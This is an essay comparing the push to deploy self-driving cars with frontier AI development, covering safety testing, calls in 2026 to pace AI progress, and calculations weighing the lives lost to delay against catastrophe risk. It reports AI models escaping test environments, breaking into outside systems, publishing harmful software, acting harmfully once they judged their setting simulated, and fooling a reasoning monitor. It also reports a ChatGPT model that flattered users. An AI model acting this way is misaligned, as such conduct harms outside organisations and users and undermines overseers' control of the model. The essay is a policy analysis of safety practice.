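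A month later, an OpenAI update gave both sides an example. The new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Supporters of fast release can say that public use exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI fixed it quickly. But OpenAI admitted that before it released the update to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. It went ahead because users in small trials liked the new version.

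### Shorter safety tests

OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Staff told the Washington Post that before the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. They also said it had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

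In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into the work. The sources blamed the shorter testing on competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true, and the number of days is a crude measure of a test's quality, but automated tests mostly look for dangers someone has already thought of.

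In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change.

In these accounts, the pressures are launch dates, rivals and products. None of the employees describes a manager defending a shorter test by citing the patients AI would cure. Most spoke anonymously, and former staff may have grievances. OpenAI has also cited safety as a reason to delay. In July 2025, Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it in August.

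### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Senior executives also signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers asked for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not say that the time had come.

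OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Soon after OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, Altman said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that each company might prefer that everyone slow down but would lose ground if it slowed down alone.

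In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and that he felt the urgency personally because his father had died of a disease that scientists learned to cure a few years later. He still asked the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was now helping to build its successors and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

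He also said he had thought little of proposals for a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Newer models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now use extra time well. In his view, even a year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

By the calculation above, a delay of one to two years could mean roughly 9 to 18 million extra cancer deaths if every cure came that much later. Amodei must therefore either expect a much shorter delay to the cures or think that avoiding a catastrophe is worth more. Either view is reasonable, but he hasn't published an estimate that readers could check.

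Altman and Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, and so did Hassabis. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk's support is notable because he had made a moral case for releasing Tesla's Autopilot early. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, though, and Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing the companies to accelerate.

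Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the companies police themselves, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf's suspicion of Anthropic's motives has some basis, because a joint slowdown can protect whichever company is ahead, and Amodei promised that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage." The suspicion is less persuasive when applied to outside evaluators, because Anthropic agreed to admit them before its rivals did.

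In Part 2, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. He had accepted that patients might wait a year or two, so he can't rule out a pause just by pointing to the cures. His case against one depends more on his fear that authoritarian states would not stop and his belief that companies can build AI safely without pausing.

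In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job. Amodei did argue at length for the medical benefits in 2024, but he has argued much less for his belief that companies can build AI safely. Without that belief, the prospect of cures would not justify continuing at any speed.

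## Where does the comparison between self-driving cars and frontier AI hold?

The arguments for hurrying self-driving cars and AI both start from the people who would die during a delay. The two cases are most alike in testing. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 after Uber had made one person, who was distracted, the last protection. In 2026, AI models under test got into real outside systems after one safeguard failed. The cases differ most in how to weigh lives saved against lives lost, because AI has no existing death rate to improve on and its worst failure could kill everyone.

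### A benefit without a baseline

Self-driving cars have a known benchmark, human drivers' deaths per mile. Researchers argued for years over which drivers to compare the cars with, but they agreed on what to count.

Frontier AI has no measure like crashes per mile, which can be used to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. When a model helps a biologist find a drug, the drug still has to get through lab work, clinical trials and a health service before it saves anyone, and nobody can say how much the model contributed. Researchers can compare a particular diagnostic tool with doctors, and a good result is a reason to get that tool into hospitals quickly, but it is a much weaker reason to train the next general model a year sooner.

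Forecasts like Amodei's cancer prediction are at about the stage that "machines will drive more safely than people" was at in 2016. The driving forecast has since come largely true on city streets, so the medical ones shouldn't be dismissed just because they are forecasts. But measured against the national death rate, Waymo's cars have prevented only about three deaths so far. Even if a forecast about AI is correct, AI could also take a long time to save many people.

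A self-driving car saves lives by doing the job people buy it for, so delaying it delays the whole benefit. A general AI model has thousands of uses, some of which help attackers. Delaying the next model postpones only part of the benefit, because existing models stay in use. However, a general model might also reduce dangers outside medicine, such as war or engineered diseases, and a delay would postpone that help too.

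### Learning from use

Iterative deployment assumes, as Uber did, that a system improves through real-world use, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had exposed kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

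The evidence supports learning from use, but not necessarily from public use. OpenAI learned from its own staff's use of the model before releasing it to the public, turning each failure into a test. Uber's software never learned to expect jaywalkers, despite repeated test drives on public roads in Tempe.

Safety lessons from self-driving cars also stay useful longer than those from frontier AI. New versions of Waymo's software drive the same streets as old ones, and the injury record has held steady across versions. A new AI model can do things the previous one could not, so some of its failures will be new.

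### When a test reaches the public

Uber deliberately tested its cars among the public, while AI companies mostly exposed the public to their tests by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model published harmful software that was installed on 15 outside systems.

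Anthropic ran these tests without the cybersecurity safeguards it builds into its released models, which is standard practice when testing what a model can do. Uber also had a real technical reason for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In each case the company removed a protection that its customers, or Volvo's, would have had. Anthropic then relied on a closed network, and Uber relied on a safety driver. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash had a similar result.

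Both companies also had records that they didn't examine in time. Uber had video of its safety drivers but rarely looked at it. Anthropic had transcripts of its tests, but its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. That search was more thorough than anything Uber did with its video before the crash, but it came after the harm.

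The comparison fails when engineers test whether they have fixed the problem. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its new software, and the simulated car braked in time. Anthropic rebuilt the worst incident as a test. The model responsible took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implied for the real world.

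Unlike a car's software, an AI model may act differently because it has concluded that its surroundings are simulated, and it may reach that conclusion too readily. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on with the task. One of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning was persuasive.

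One 2026 case is closer to road testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Outside investigators have less power over the AI companies than they had over Uber. The NTSB investigated the Tempe crash under its own legal authority and took 20 months. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an agreement with the company that initially runs for eight weeks. The terms are generous, letting METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information, but Anthropic chose to offer them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*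 (2026) reported that Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but that OpenAI's pilot program appeared much more restrictive.

### Uber's shutdown and OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's incidents were larger. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 thousands of the company's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and tightened its controls. On September 20, another agent working on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot.

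OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Uber had similarly assumed in its design that the safety driver would act during the second when the software held back the brakes.

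| | Uber, 2018 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A test car killed a pedestrian | An agent under test reached the public internet |
| What stopped | All testing on public roads | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| For how long | Nine months | 11 days |
| What changed at the restart | Two people per car, a one-mile loop, 25 mph at most | No live internet access in frontier training |

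OpenAI resumed AI training on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported the internet cutoff three weeks later in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. They include a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

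OpenAI's pause was much shorter, but the event behind it was also much less harmful, as far as anyone knows. Transluce, an independent research company, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI stopped everything over a few queries to a chatbot, while Uber's managers did not respond that way to Robbie Miller's warning about damaged cars. It is less reassuring that OpenAI needed a second pause within three months. Like Waymo with its freeway rides, it had restarted with a fault still in place.

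OpenAI also set its own conditions for stopping and restarting. Uber stopped voluntarily too, but Arizona's governor then suspended its permission to test, so it could not have resumed testing in Tempe when it chose. OpenAI's competitors carried on. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August, after the first pause, that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, and neither company was stopping.

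### Who bears the risk

The two cases are alike in their lack of consent. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither had the organisations whose systems the AI models entered, nor the ChatGPT users whose private images OpenAI's agents leaked onto the internet, an incident that Kahn also describes.

The comparison does not hold for the risk of a worldwide catastrophe. A city can keep test cars off its streets, and a fatal fault in a self-driving car kills people near it. If a future AI system caused a worldwide catastrophe, it would also kill people who had never used AI and whose governments had banned it. Volunteers could not accept that risk on everyone else's behalf.

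A whole fleet can also fail at once, because every car runs the same software, though the number of deaths is limited. If a faulty update had made each of the 3,871 robotaxis that Waymo recalled in June 2026 kill one person, the toll would have equalled about 39 days of ordinary US road deaths. That would have been a disaster, and the company would then have grounded the cars. A fleet of many millions could do far more damage, but people would still be alive to switch it off and learn from the failure.

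Templeton's argument for taking risks in testing depends on the harm from a test car being limited. He could say roughly how many people a dangerous car would kill and weigh those deaths against the lives saved later. For AI, the possible loss includes everyone, and engineers could not learn from it.

### A break-even calculation

The lives lost to delay still count, even against a catastrophe, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide, and that starting a year later would mean losing one full year of that benefit. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. A year's delay saves more people than it costs, on average, if

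cut in the chance of catastrophe × 8 billion > 6 million

Six million is 0.075 percent of 8 billion, so a delay that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would be worth it, counting only people now alive. The answer changes a great deal with the inputs.

| Assumption changed | Cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 points |
| AI would prevent nearly all of the world's 62 million deaths a year | 0.78 points |
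| The year's delay postpones cures by only three months | 0.019 points |
| Count years of life: 15 for each patient saved, 40 for each person killed in a catastrophe | 0.028 points |
| The catastrophe kills one person in ten | 0.75 points |
| Count 100 billion future people as well | 0.006 points |

On the first row's terms, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent could justify a year's delay if it removed even a hundredth of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.05 percent could not justify it even if it removed all the risk. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time would greatly reduce the risk. If it cut the chance of extinction by even one percentage point, a 13-year delay would be justified on the same terms.

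By the same figures, if OpenAI's pause delayed every future cure by 11 days, about 180,000 more people would die, and the pause would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points to offset those deaths. It probably delayed cures very little, since the company paused only its most capable models.

Nobody can measure changes this small. Road deaths happen every day, yet measuring a car's death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and no comparable test exists for extinction. The calculation is still useful because it shifts the debate to whether a delay would lower the risk at all, which depends on what researchers do with the time and on whether rivals stop too.

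### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) develops a much fuller version of the "delay costs lives" argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He answers the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies by saying that everyone is dying anyway, and counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes.

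He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when

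(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The launch is therefore worthwhile for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. With a gain of only 20 years, to a life expectancy of 60, the same formula gives a threshold of 33 percent.

Waiting might make the launch safer, though, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Let p be the chance of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, 1/40, and n the chance with it, 1/1,400. The best waiting time in years is

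t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m + r) / (m − n) ]

and if the answer is negative, the best policy is to launch at once. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 20 percent.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best wait | Chance of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1 percent |

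Waiting is pointless when research hardly helps and soon over when research helps a great deal, so the longest waits come when research helps a moderate amount. Most people would find the recommendation in the second row monstrous, since it is to launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

One simplification makes the model's recommended wait too short. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which means 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. People have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths come late, so a short delay leads to about a third as many deaths as the formula assumes. With the real death rate, the wait increases from 2.6 years to a little over four, and the risk at launch falls to about 1 percent.

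Bostrom then adds complications. Waiting looks better if people care less about the distant future or if each extra year of life matters less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also much more pleasant, launching early looks better. Most of these changes move the best date by months or a few years.

Bostrom divides the wait before release into two phases. Before the system exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study the system itself, and Bostrom expects rapid progress for some months, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it.

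The 2026 incidents raise a problem for this advice. In Bostrom's models, all of the danger comes at launch, so developers can safely hold a finished system while they study it. But the Anthropic and OpenAI AI models that reached outside systems were being tested at the time. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, the danger would come before the pause.

He is also wary of pauses in practice. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to stop later, when stopping would help more. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He is least worried about a company using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thought any lead at the time was only a few months. He says his analysis does not by itself support any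 particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

Much of the disagreement is about whom to count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and the online version opens by warning that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors. In a 2003 paper, he showed that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction. The last row of the break-even table illustrates this with a small number of future people.

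Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One commented that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a sum of life-years leaves this out. The reply was that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours speed. That answers the point about children better than the point about the world ending. Many people would sacrifice years of their own lives to avoid being the last generation, but the paper's formula treats 8 billion deaths in one day as 8 billion separate deaths.

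Bostrom's comparison with surgery is also weakest on consent. A patient chooses the operation, but a few companies and governments would decide for everyone when to launch frontier AI. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people have more to lose. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour speed. But he also notes that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence, and those are more likely motives for the people who control the date.

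*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a less extreme result earlier. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would rationally accept even higher risks. A few percent of 8 billion people equals well over a century of road deaths worldwide.

### Borrowing from other industries

AI companies tend to cite older industries as models of careful testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run of the kind involved in the incident continues. The company says it is working towards a full safety case, but doubts it can make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

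Self-driving cars are in one respect a closer precedent for frontier AI than nuclear power is. Like AI developers, their makers had to test learning software whose failures they could not list in advance, and they did so among the public while racing each other. However many lives the technology will save, Uber's experience supports keeping a second safeguard when engineers switch off the first, and giving someone outside the project the power to stop it.

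RAND's *The Enemy of Good* takes its title from the saying that the perfect is the enemy of the good, and argues for selling imperfect self-driving cars early. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the same saying to argue for passing imperfect safety rules early. It proposes that governments agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn. The saying fits AI better when applied to rules, because lawmakers can amend a weak rule next year, but nobody could recall a model whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

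The trucking bill before Congress makes the human driver the standard for a safety case. That standard is hard to meet, but a truck maker knows what it is. A frontier AI company would first have to choose a safety baseline for its model.
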